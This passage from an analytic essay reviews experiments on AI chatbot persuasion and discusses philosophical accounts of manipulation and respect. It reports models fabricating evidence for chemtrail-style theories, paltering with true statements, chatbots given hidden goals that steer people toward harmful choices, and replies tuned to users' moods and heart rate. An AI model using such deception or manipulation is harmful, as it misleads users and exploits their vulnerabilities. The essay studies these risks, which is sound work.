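The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations in which the AI was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and it often ended up arguing against the theory while setting out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the AI argued for the theory but had about 64% of the effect it had without the instruction. An automated fact-checker with web access rated 5.9% of the promoting AI's claims clearly false, down from 22.8% in the second study.

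So the AI could still raise belief in mostly false theories by saying mostly true things. Researchers call this "paltering", or using true statements to give a false impression. For instance, a chatbot could tell someone that governments have carried out secret tests on their own citizens, which is true, without mentioning that this is no evidence about the trails behind passenger jets. Checking each sentence would not catch the problem, because the false impression comes from the sentences taken together.

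In the fourth study, the researchers tested four newer models with a prompt that explicitly allowed them to make up evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theory by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. This kind of safeguard is therefore possible, but users can't assume that the model they are talking to has one.

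The harm was at least reversible. In the first study, people who had heard the false case and then received a correction ended up 5.8 points below where they had started. Those who changed their minds again had good reason to trust the AI's claims less, because they had just learned that it had misled them, so they weren't necessarily following whoever had spoken last. But a deployer who meant to deceive people would not send a correction.

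The fourth study also asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by about 24 percentage points. Promotion raised it by at most about 9 points with any model, and none of these increases was statistically significant. The posts were only an exercise, but people may demand more of a claim before vouching for it to others than before believing it themselves.

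### People who resisted

The average results don't show how much participants argued with the chatbot. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) draw on their own reading of the public transcripts from the 2024 experiments to examine how people resisted it. They found that resistance was especially important among those most invested in their theory.

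Some of these participants treated the AI as a naive person. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Another thought the model missed nuance and took anything written down as true. Wardle and colleagues call this "negative anthropomorphism", which means attributing human faults to a machine and then dismissing what it says because of them. A third participant was less willing than the AI to accept official government sources as proof of transparency.

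The last two replies are also objections that deserve an answer. Language models do learn from what people have written, and someone who suspects the government of a cover-up has a reason not to take the government's word for it. To answer her, the AI would have to find evidence from a source she trusts or show why officials couldn't have faked the evidence. Just citing another official report wouldn't address her objection. GPT-4o likewise often replied without addressing the objection when it defended the unpopular side of the debate about feminism.

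Resistance is partly a good sign for autonomy. These people faced an AI arguing against them with a huge stock of evidence, and they could still tell it they disagreed and keep their belief. A method that overpowered people's judgment would presumably leave fewer of them able to do this. But they could also have been resisting for bad reasons, and Wardle and colleagues warn that such conversations might strengthen the beliefs of people who resist. Their examples show what some participants said, but not how common each kind of resistance was.

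They raise a similar doubt about the people who did change their minds. A fall in belief from 80 to 60 looks the same whether a participant weighed the evidence or gave in to what seemed an all-knowing machine. Someone who knows little about how chatbots produce their claims may be especially likely to give in. *Just the Facts* partly answers them, because even people with little trust in AI shifted their beliefs a good deal, and because removing the evidence removed most of the effect. However, evidence can also impress someone who doesn't assess it. The reverse experiments make this possibility hard to dismiss, since people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions.

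### Beneficial persuasion and respectful persuasion

Persuasion is beneficial if it leaves a person better off, for example with a truer belief. It is respectful if the persuader is honest and lets the person weigh the reasons and decide for herself. Suppose a man believes the moon landings were faked, and his nephew changes his mind by showing him a forged letter from an Apollo engineer. The man has lost a false belief, but his nephew has deceived him. If the nephew had shown him real photographs and the man had kept his belief, the nephew would have respected him without benefiting him.

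Much of the evidence suggests that the debunking conversations were respectful as well as beneficial. The AI addressed the reasons each participant had given, nearly all its claims were true, and it changed people's beliefs far less when it couldn't use evidence. People who were more willing to revise their beliefs in response to evidence also changed them more, although the researchers measured this willingness about 12 days after the conversation. On Mitchell and Douglas's account, someone who gave up a theory because she recognised the reasons the AI gave was rationally persuaded, if we count the researchers' intentions as the speaker's.

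Costello, Pennycook and Rand also started from the respectful assumption that people who believe conspiracy theories might change their minds if someone answered their actual arguments. Many psychologists had explained these beliefs as meeting a need for certainty or control, and had concluded that facts would make little difference to believers.

The experiments are weakest on honesty about the AI's aim. In the 2024 experiments, the researchers told participants that they were talking to an AI, and said they did this to avoid deception. But participants also read that the AI was neutral, when its instructions were to persuade them. A participant would naturally take "neutral" to mean that the AI was not trying to influence her answer. The word could also be defended as meaning that the AI had no political loyalties, and the fact-checker found no liberal or conservative bias in its claims.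 Still, in Habermas's terms, she would think the conversation was aimed at understanding when the AI had been instructed to pursue a result.

The disclosure result gives the researchers only a partial defence. If people's beliefs change almost as much when they know the aim, then hiding it probably didn't cause most of the original effect. But participants had a claim to know what the conversation was for, much as patients have a claim to be asked before surgery even if most would agree to it. The result also makes the lack of disclosure harder to justify, because the researchers could apparently have disclosed the aim with little loss of effect.

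A method that spreads falsehoods as easily as it corrects them can still be respectful, though critics may argue otherwise. A book of lies can have the same layout as a textbook without making the textbook disrespectful. When GPT-4o invented evidence for chemtrails, it gave the participant no reasons at all in Mitchell and Douglas's sense, because the evidence was false. Paltering is closer to their example of Daphne, who uses true statements to suggest that a closed shop is open. The debunking AI neither invented evidence nor paltered on any large scale.

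The reverse experiments show that nobody can judge whether persuasion was respectful by its form or by how it felt to the person. The honest and the dishonest conversations were both tailored, full of apparent facts and open to objections, and participants liked the dishonest ones slightly better. Participants had to rely on whoever wrote the prompt and trained the model for the claims to be true.

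The measures of success also don't capture everything that respect requires. Study 1 of *Just the Facts* found no detectable connection between finding common ground with a participant and how far her belief fell, so a deployer who cared only about reducing belief could leave out the common ground. But by Kant's standard, we owe other people an honest search for what they have got right, whether or not it helps to persuade them.

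The persuasive prompt has another flaw that good results can hide. It told the AI to argue against whatever theory the participant had named, even if it was true. In the reverse experiments, the automated fact-checker classed about 2% of the participants' theories as true and 91% as false. If someone had correctly worked out that a company had hidden its product's dangers, the AI would have been instructed to talk her out of it. It might fail or decline to try, but her evidence could not change its goal. The prompt that only asked the AI to inform people didn't specify a conclusion, so the AI could follow it by telling her she was right.

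## Conversation and single message compared in experiments

In the debunking experiments, a single message had about 79% of the dialogue's effect. Researchers who made similar comparisons on political and health topics have found anything from a clear advantage for conversation to none. For premise 2, the source of any advantage matters more than its size. A chatbot might persuade a parent more than a letter does because it answers her objections, so that the extra persuasion works through her own reasoning. It might also persuade her by giving her more claims than she can weigh, which is closer to pressure.

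### Seven turns against 200 words

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found the 41 to 52% advantage for conversation that Simon reported. Their three experiments had 76,977 participants in the UK and covered 707 political issues. A language model tried to move each person towards a set position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after. In two of the experiments, some people instead read a 200-word persuasive message from the model and could not reply.

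In the accepted version of their *Science* paper, Hackenburg and colleagues report that GPT-4o's message moved readers 6.1 points and that conversation with it moved people 2.94 points more. With GPT-4.5, the message moved readers 6.9 points and conversation added 3.60. For a fair comparison, they left out the conversations in which they had used a second model to pick GPT-4.5's most persuasive replies.

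Participants could leave after two turns and still receive their fee, but they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. This makes it less likely that the extra persuasion came from people feeling trapped.

A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. Those figures cover only the conversations, so they don't show whether the advantage over the written message lasted.

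### More claims and more minutes

Most adults can read 200 words in about a minute. People who talked with the model spent roughly nine times as long on the issue, usually read more text, and could object. The experiment changed all three at once, so the extra 2.94 points cannot be attributed to the chance to object.

The quantity of information probably explains some of conversation's advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasive strategies and counted the checkable claims in each conversation. The most effective strategy, supplying many facts and pieces of evidence, moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. First drawing out people's own views did worse than the bare instruction, even though that strategy makes the most use of their ability to reply.

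Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion. At that rate, GPT-4o would need about ten extra claims to account for its advantage over its written message, but the average conversation in the study contained 5.6 claims in total. This check is rough, because GPT-4o may have made more claims than the average model and the rate comes from comparing conversations with each other. Still, it suggests that the number of claims does not fully explain the advantage. The rest could come from the extra minutes of attention, answers to objections, or both.

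An automated fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims as more true than false. But what made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With the other strategies, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate.

People apparently responded to how much the models told them, whether or not it was true. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. A false claim is not a reason in Mitchell and Douglas's sense, so some of what these participants took for reasons did not qualify.

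### Comparisons that found little or no advantage

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) report that conversation did not clearly persuade people more than a single message, although they had predicted before the experiments that it would. They used GPT-4 to try to persuade 1,862 Americans about immigration and 1,819 about the place of teachers' own political views in the classroom. Some participants read a single message, either generic or fitted to their background. Others had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 either argued for a position or interviewed them about their own reasons for change. All four approaches moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points.

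The study was large enough to detect differences of two points or more, so it should have detected an advantage of the size Hackenburg and colleagues found. The results might conflict because the studies used different models, countries and issues, or because the conversations added little new content. When Argyle and colleagues had a language model summarize the main argument each participant received, the summaries were much the same for messages and conversations. If conversation is more persuasive mostly because it delivers more information, it would have little advantage here. But the interviews also changed opinions, even though GPT-4 gave no new information in them, so information can't be the only thing that persuades people.

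Participants moved closer to their opponents' opinions, but they did not typically become more willing to see the opposing view as reasonable and deserving of respect.

Conversation also had no advantage in the HPV vaccine trial, where the government's written material raised parents' intentions to vaccinate at least as much as the ordinary chatbot did. Both had a three-minute minimum, which reduced the difference in time spent. The content differed as well as the format, but the comparison is close to the choice facing a health agency, which already has a leaflet and wants to know whether a chatbot would do better.

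The trial's briefer chatbot had a smaller effect, which fits the idea that chatbots persuade less when they give less information. But in the debunking experiments, halving the length of the replies did not weaken the effect, perhaps because a short rebuttal of one person's evidence can be enough.

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled 12 comparisons of AI with human persuaders from seven studies and found no significant difference between single messages and conversations (p = .525). They count eight single-message comparisons and four conversational ones, but their table lists seven and five.

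This null result is weaker evidence against conversation than it looks. Hölbling and colleagues measured the difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans, and tested whether it was larger in conversation. If AI and humans were equally persuasive in single messages and conversation doubled the effect of both, the difference would still be zero and the analysis would not detect the improvement. Both of their vaccine comparisons used single messages, so they aren't evidence about vaccine chatbots.

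When Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for topic and language model, AI did significantly worse in single messages than in conversations. But they warn of overfitting, which happens when an analysis has too many adjustable parts for its data and fits chance patterns. In their table, every GPT-3 comparison used a single message and every Claude comparison used conversation. Only GPT-4 appears in both formats, and its conversations were about politics while its single messages were stories about health.

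OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an early test of spoken persuasion on more than 3,800 Americans. An AI audio clip had 78% of the effect of a human clip, and an AI conversation had 65% of the effect of a human conversation. These percentages have different baselines, so they don't show which AI format changed opinions more. A week later, OpenAI measured effects of 0.8% for the AI conversations and −0.72% for the AI clips, so neither format had much lasting effect.

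### Expert debaters and a slowed-down AI

If conversation is more persuasive because it provides more information, a chatbot that provides less should be less persuasive, even when people can still reply. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, a set of four experiments with 18,978 conversations. They had no single-message group, so they could not compare the two formats, but they varied how much an AI wrote within a conversation.

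One experiment compared an AI with 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters helped to choose the political issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The AI still moved participants' views 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

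The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. This cut the AI's lead to 4.1 points. In the same experiment, another group of participants talked with an AI limited to roughly a debater's message length and speed. It sent messages of about 55 words after 92 seconds, while the unrestricted AI sent 294 words in under a second. The restricted AI tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

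Slowing the AI cut its claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across the 13 human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

Suppose a parent would change her mind after reading 37 claims about a vaccine but not after 12. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three possible explanations, which their data can't distinguish. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to her. In either case she could be responding to reasons. Or she might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, in which case she would be counting the claims without weighing them.

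The restriction also changed two things at once, because someone who waits a minute and a half for a short reply gets fewer reasons and has more time to think about the previous one. Either change could make her harder to persuade. Comparing an AI that sends long messages slowly with one that sends short messages quickly would help separate the two effects.

When the AI was slower and briefer, participants rated both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only about half as much. This suggests that the AI became less persuasive mainly because it conveyed less information, not because it seemed less friendly.

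But people's feeling that they have learned something is a poor guide to whether they have. False claims were as strongly associated with that feeling as true ones. People were also barely more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). Participants had little time to check a claim, because the conversation ended if either side was inactive for four minutes.

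The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. The less-informed people may have had more to learn, or they may have been less able to spot a bad argument.

### The same facts in an essay and a chat

Experiments can deal with the difference in quantity by giving everyone the same facts, as Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026) did in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*. They presented five arguments for recycling or public transit, each with a supporting fact, to 43 people as an essay, a chat or a text-based game. The chatbot kept track of which facts it had covered, and participants could not end the session until it had covered all five.

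In the chat group, 79% of participants said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 29% of those who read the essay. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they came to believe that recycling or public transit was effective, or in whether they intended to recycle or use transit more.

An example chat from Alavi and colleagues shows how a person can come to see a topic as more important without weighing reasons. The chatbot claims that the average commuter saves over $10,000 a year by using public transit, and asks what the participant would do with the money. The participant calls the number shocking and decides on a new laptop and phone. The participant imagines the benefit but does not ask whose savings the figure describes or how it was calculated.

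Alavi and colleagues also tested what people remembered 24 hours later. On average, the chat group answered 2.93 of five questions correctly, the game group 2.60 and the essay group 2.07. These differences favor conversation but were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only 14 or 15 people in each group. The game group scored higher than the essay group despite reporting that they had learned less, which is a reason to distrust people's own sense of how much they have learned.

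Chat participants may have remembered more because they spent longer with the same five facts. The chats lasted almost ten minutes on average, while essay readers could leave after three minutes at most. Within the chat and game groups, however, quiz scores were not meaningfully associated with the number of turns or the length of the session.

### From a larger effect to a judgment about respect

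In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a comment in *Science*, Argyle (2025) describes an ideal in which people yield only to the "unforced force of the better argument". She adds that this works only if they can consider reliable information about many positions. A chatbot instructed to persuade gives reasons for one position, so it could answer every objection well and still fall short of this ideal if the user never hears the other side.

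Wardle and colleagues' doubt about the debunking conversations also applies here, because the same change in a rating can come from weighing reasons or from giving in. Suppose two parents both become 10 points more willing to vaccinate. One asked about her daughter's allergy, understood the answer and no longer had a reason to refuse. The other read 30 claims in 15 minutes, could not think of a reply and gave in.

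Four other measures would help to tell these parents apart.

| Measure | If she weighed the reasons | If she gave way to pressure | Evidence from the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of reasons | She can explain later why she changed her mind | She remembers the conclusion but not the case for it | Alavi and colleagues tested recall of facts after a day; in the *Levers* study, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to explain any change immediately afterwards |
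| Accuracy of new beliefs | Where she can check claims, true ones persuade her more | False claims persuade her as well as true ones | Both studies by Hackenburg's teams checked the AI's claims; the debunking experiments tracked belief in mostly false theories |
| Counterarguments voiced | She objects, and changes her mind after a good answer | She stops objecting, or never starts | Tomaino measured how often people disagreed with a supposed AI |
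| Later endorsement | She stands by the change after hearing the other side | She drops it or wishes she had not agreed | Several teams repeated their attitude questions weeks or months later |

None of these measures is decisive by itself. A parent can remember a fact without having used it as a reason. A careful reader may believe a false statistic because she has no way to check it, so the accuracy of her beliefs depends on the speaker as well as on her reasoning. People argue less when they think they are talking to an AI, so someone who stops objecting may have run out of objections or may just not be voicing them.

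Experimenters could separate the effect of being able to object from the effect of getting more information by showing one group transcripts of another group's conversations, at the same pace. The readers would get the same claims and spend the same time, but the replies would answer someone else's objections. If the readers changed their minds less than the participants did, the difference would have to come from taking part, for example because participants got answers to their own questions. Experimenters could then check whether people changed their minds most just after a good answer to an objection, which would help show whether they were reasoning.

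The follow-ups provide some indirect evidence about pressure. In the expert study, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to evaluate its claims and argue back. Between five and ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Earlier research indicates that attitudes formed with little thought tend to fade sooner, but the AI's effect did not fade proportionally faster than the human persuaders'. The results therefore give no sign that people thought less about what the AI told them, though the remaining effects are too small and uncertain to show that they thought harder.

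A parent may keep an opinion simply because nobody has challenged it since, so a lasting rating doesn't show that she endorses it. A better test would be to show her the system prompt, the best opposing arguments and a list of any false claims, and then ask whether she stands by the change and accepts how it came about.

Giving people the same choice again comes somewhat closer to this test. In the last experiment of the expert study, participants talked with either an AI or a professional fundraiser and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7. When participants received another £1 and the same choice about four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect an effect of either conversation. People may have forgotten the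 reasons or felt they had already given enough, so the result doesn't show that they regretted the first donation. But it also gives no evidence that the AI had left them with a reason to give that they still acted on.

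## Replies fitted to the person

Premise 4 is that nothing else about conversation with an AI cancels the advantage of being able to answer back. A chatbot tailors its replies to the person it is talking to, which might cancel that advantage, but good teachers tailor their explanations too. A teacher who gave a struggling pupil and a bored one the same explanation would teach at least one of them badly, and ignoring the difference would not show either of them more respect. If tailoring wrongs someone, it must be because of what the speaker tailors his words to, or why he does it.

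### What a reply can fit

A chatbot can fit its replies to a parent's reasons, her knowledge, her values, or her moods and weaknesses.

Suppose a mother writes that her daughter is eleven and won't be having sex for years, so the HPV vaccine can wait. The chatbot might reply, "It works best before she is exposed to the virus, so having years to spare is a reason to do it now." This reply addresses the reason she gave and argues that it supports vaccinating now. She can then ask for the evidence, or say that she has other reasons for waiting.

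If a mother asks whether the vaccine could infect her daughter, the chatbot might say, "No. It contains copies of a protein from the virus's shell, but no virus." If the mother is a nurse, it could say that the vaccine contains virus-like particles without viral DNA. Both parents learn the same fact in words they understand. But if the chatbot left fainting off the list of side effects because a parent seemed easily frightened, it would be deciding what she could cope with rather than adjusting its wording for her.

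Parents also care about different things. If a parent wants her daughter to be free to shape her own life, the chatbot might say, "Treatment for cervical cancer can leave a woman unable to have children, and the vaccine makes that less likely." If a parent has talked about looking after others, it might say that a vaccinated girl is less likely to pass the virus on. Both replies are true, and each gives either parent a reason to vaccinate. The danger is in what the chatbot leaves out. If it never told a conservative parent that HPV is sexually transmitted, because she might object, it would be acting like Mitchell and Douglas's politician, who tells each audience only what it will like.

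The last kind of tailoring, to a person's mood, looks the worst, though it can also help. Suppose a parent writes at midnight that she is exhausted and has just remembered a dentist's appointment her daughter missed. The chatbot replies, "You already feel bad about the dentist. Imagine how you'd feel if you forgot this and she got cancer." The missed appointment has no bearing on whether the vaccine is a good idea. The chatbot could have written, "It's late, and you don't have to decide tonight. Would you like a few questions to take to the nurse?" That reply also fits her mood, but it helps her decide when she is less tired instead of using her tiredness to pressure her.

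### Two accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing her decisions by targeting and exploiting her vulnerabilities as a decision-maker. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting her. Some vulnerabilities, such as the tendency to follow a crowd, are common to nearly everyone, while others are personal. The paper cites a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, which described an ability to tell when teenage users felt stressed, anxious or useless. Facebook said it had never used this ability to target advertisements at them.

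In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulation need not be hidden. He borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which Mike does not want his daughter Janice to visit New York. Over a weekend he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Klenk thinks Mike manipulates Janice even though he conceals nothing. In his view, carelessness is the trait manipulators share.

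Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* describes an "indifference view", on which a manipulator is careless about reasons. He wants his influence to work, but he doesn't choose his method in order to reveal reasons to the other person. Because the view concerns the function of an influence rather than anyone's intention, it can apply to a website's design or a chatbot even if nobody intended the result. On Susser and colleagues' account, by contrast, a critic of a chatbot has to find the intention in the people who built or deployed it.

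Both accounts allow the reply about waiting and the plain description of the vaccine, because neither reply exploits a weakness and each helps the parent see something relevant. Both also allow appeals to her values if the chatbot chose them because she would understand their force, and if it would give her the other considerations when she asked. The two accounts differ on the dentist.

### Where the accounts disagree

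| What the chatbot does | Hidden-influence account | Indifference account |
|---|---|---|
| Openly uses the missed dentist's appointment to make her feel guilty | Not manipulation if she sees what it is doing | Manipulation |
| Tells a vivid story to help her grasp a real risk, without saying why it chose a story | Probably manipulation, though perhaps justified | Not manipulation |
| Sends whichever accurate reply a program predicts will move her most | Not manipulation unless it exploits a weakness | Manipulation |

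Susser and colleagues do not count open guilt trips as manipulation, because someone who knows that another person is trying to influence her can take that into account when she decides. They suspect that most apparent examples of open manipulation are failed attempts to hide it. But a tired parent may recognise the guilt trip and still feel guilty, so the indifference account is more accurate here. Janice's case is less clear than the chatbot's. Mike believes that she ought to feel guilty about worrying her parents, so he could claim to be showing her a reason, but bringing up the dentist cannot be defended that way.

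The chatbot might tell the vivid story to a parent who can't forget a news report about a girl who collapsed after an injection. Statistics have made no impression on her, so the chatbot describes a woman who had cervical cancer at 31. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar case, a cafeteria that puts healthier food at eye level. They call this plausibly manipulative because it relies on a bias and works outside the customer's awareness, but add that manipulation can still be justified. They also think better of influences that correct a bias than of those that exploit one, which counts in the story's favor. On the indifference account, the story is acceptable because it is meant to make her see how serious the risk is.

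Programs that predict which reply will work already exist. In the *Levers* study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and this second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With two open-source Llama models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The procedure selected replies only for their persuasive effect, so the drop in accuracy is the kind of result one would expect on the indifference account. To apply Susser and colleagues' account, we would also need to know why the chosen reply was effective. If a parent changed her mind because the reply contained better evidence, it did not exploit a vulnerability.

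One objection to the indifference account is that it counts too much persuasion as manipulation. A barrister, for example, also chooses arguments because they will work on a jury. The HPV trial's chatbot was instructed to persuade, so on a strict reading it was manipulative even though its replies seem to have been accurate. A defender of the account could answer that barristers work under rules of evidence, which are meant to keep the jury focused on relevant reasons. A health agency could impose similar rules by telling its chatbot to use only accurate and relevant considerations and to mention those on the other side. The aim of revealing reasons would then partly explain what the chatbot wrote.

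### What conversation adds

To tailor a letter to a parent, the writer first has to learn about her. If he uses a questionnaire, she can see that it is collecting information, and she can leave questions blank. In a conversation, she gives the information while thinking about something else. She might mention the dentist to explain why she was up late, without meaning to tell a health agency that she feels guilty.

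The parent also shows the chatbot which arguments work on her. If she answers one with "I suppose that's true" and ignores the next, the chatbot can return to the first without any special equipment. Susser and colleagues, writing about websites and apps, observed that digital platforms, unlike billboards, keep learning about the people who use them. This is even more true of chatbots, because the parent tells the chatbot in words what she thinks of its arguments.

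The learning can continue after she closes the window. A deployer can keep summaries of her chats for next time, or a developer can train a model on thousands of people's conversations, as in the *Levers* study. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested summaries with people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the researchers rewrote a summary of each person's earlier conversations every night and put it in the next day's system prompt. During a pilot, they noticed the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation and changed its instructions to stop this. A chatbot can therefore start playing on someone's mood without anyone intending it, which is a problem for accounts that define manipulation by intention.

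The chatbot has to use what the parent says to answer her objections, so a critic of tailoring can't ask it to ignore her remarks. If it did, it would be no more useful to her than the leaflet. But the chatbot can use the same remarks to work out which doubt to address or which fear to play on. The critic can reasonably ask that it use them to help her understand the decision, and not to find out when she will give in.

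### Hidden goals in money and personal troubles

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to talk with one of three chatbots about imagined decisions. The neutral chatbot tried to benefit the user. The second had a hidden goal of steering the user towards a particular harmful option, and the third had the same kind of goal plus psychological tactics such as charm, guilt and urgency. Some participants chose what to buy, and others chose how to handle a personal difficulty. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying an excessive product or blaming oneself.

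Participants rated the options before and after the conversation. In the personal decisions, they switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the hidden-goal chatbot and 41.5% with the one that also had tactics, compared with 12.8% with the neutral chatbot. In the financial decisions, the figures were about 60% for both manipulative chatbots. The neutral chatbot's figure is 35.8% in the paper's abstract but 28.3% in its results, so the exact difference is uncertain, though large either way.

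The chatbot with tactics fitted them to the situation. It tried to induce pleasant feelings in 45.8% of its replies about personal difficulties and 29.8% of those about purchases, where it more often used urgency, diversion and justification. Yet the tactics did not clearly increase harmful choices, and they may have made the influence easier to notice. In the financial decisions, 28.9% of participants who talked to this chatbot mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those whose chatbot had only a hidden goal. Most people in both groups still called the chatbot helpful.

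This experiment is better evidence about hidden goals than about tailoring. All three chatbots could respond to what participants typed, and the large differences came from the chatbots' goals. The decisions were also hypothetical, and people may follow a chatbot's advice more readily when their own money is not at stake. But the result fits the indifference account in one respect, because a chatbot could lead people towards bad choices without any special knowledge of human weakness.

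### Replies fitted to a pulse

In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the chatbot received information that participants had never expressed. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset with built-in sensors, and each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In two of the conversations, the model received data on how their heart rate and pupil size had varied during the latest turn, along with instructions to infer their state, choose a suitable tone, and not mention the signals. In the other two, it received neither. Participants learned about the sensing between the second and third conversations.

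During the first two conversations, participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had their signals (3.75 versus 2.33). Across all four conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards its position when it had the signals, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 1.07. Their opinions moved at least one point towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without them.

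These results do not show that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly. The chatbot received the data and the instructions together, and they changed how it argued. About 68% of its replies contained a question mark with sensing on, compared with 92% with sensing off, and the conversations were slightly shorter. Participants may have found it more persuasive simply because it asserted more and asked less. If so, the adaptation made the exchange a little less like a dialogue.

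After participants learned about the sensing, the chatbot's advantage in rated persuasiveness shrank to 0.33 points, which could be due to chance. Their opinions did not clearly move less. But the informed conversations always came last, so Wei and colleagues can't separate the effect of knowing from that of being on a third or fourth conversation. One participant said afterwards that they knew about the signals but couldn't tell what the chatbot was doing with them. On Susser and colleagues' definition, an influence can stay covert in that situation, because someone who knows a sensor is on may still be unable to work out how it has shaped what the chatbot says.

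Sensing also removes a protection people normally have in conversation. A parent can choose not to mention a fear, but she can't stop her pupils from widening. A chatbot that adjusts its replies to her pulse is responding to something she never offered as a reason.

### How much personalization adds

Many people expected personalization to make AI far more persuasive. In 2023, *Artificial Influence* called personalized persuasion at scale a potentially "dramatic force multiplier". Part of its evidence was that 76% of customers were frustrated by unpersonalized recommendations, but shoppers' preference for personalization doesn't show that it changes their minds.

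The best current estimate of personalization's effect on persuasion is small. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three methods in the *Levers* study. They gave the model each person's initial opinion and written explanation of it, trained models on conversations labelled with such information plus nine demographic and political details, and used the same information to train the program that picked replies. Averaged over all three methods, personalization added 0.43 percentage points of persuasion (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The average conversation moved people 9.4 points, so personalization accounted for very little of the change.

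Models told to use moral reframing, which means presenting a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, were less persuasive than models simply told to be as persuasive as they could. This counts against the idea that appeals to values are an especially powerful technique, at least when these models use them.

Other results are mixed. Argyle and colleagues' fitted messages did about as well as their generic ones. Akbulut and colleagues describe work by Matz and others in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than generic ones did, including in what they were willing to pay. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given demographic details about its opponent, was more persuasive than a human in roughly two-thirds of trials. This compares an AI with a person, so it doesn't show how much the details contributed.

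Bad guesses about a person can backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals. Personalized appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of the studies. In both, appeals fitted to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. A parent who receives a reply written for somebody else probably notices, and may wonder what the agency has assumed about her.

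Akbulut and colleagues studied 992 people over five days and found that participants' sense of closeness to the chatbot, and their view of its competence and usefulness, changed mainly because they kept using it. Personalization made little difference to these perceptions. It did affect how people sought advice and shared information, and the effects differed depending on whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations or had a profile from a survey. A parent who tells a chatbot more about herself gives it more information to use later, although these outcomes don't measure persuasion.

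The evidence has two gaps that matter for the undecided parent. We can learn little from the 0.43 points about the value of answering her stated reasons, since the model could do that in every conversation. The *Levers* study also personalized by opinions and demographics, not by passing moods. Wei and colleagues came closer to testing moods, but with only 24 people. Evidence on single messages is also thin, since Hölbling and colleagues found only one study in their review that explicitly personalized what an AI wrote.

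### Whether small effects make the worry idle

If personalization adds less than half a point, an objector may say, then philosophers are worrying about a power that chatbots hardly have.

But people can wrong someone without getting what they want. Suppose a man secretly reads his wife's diary to find something he can use in an argument about money, and then loses the argument. She still has a complaint against him. Similarly, the parent might roll her eyes at the remark about the dentist and go to bed without booking an appointment, but the agency has still used her guilt to try to get her to book one.

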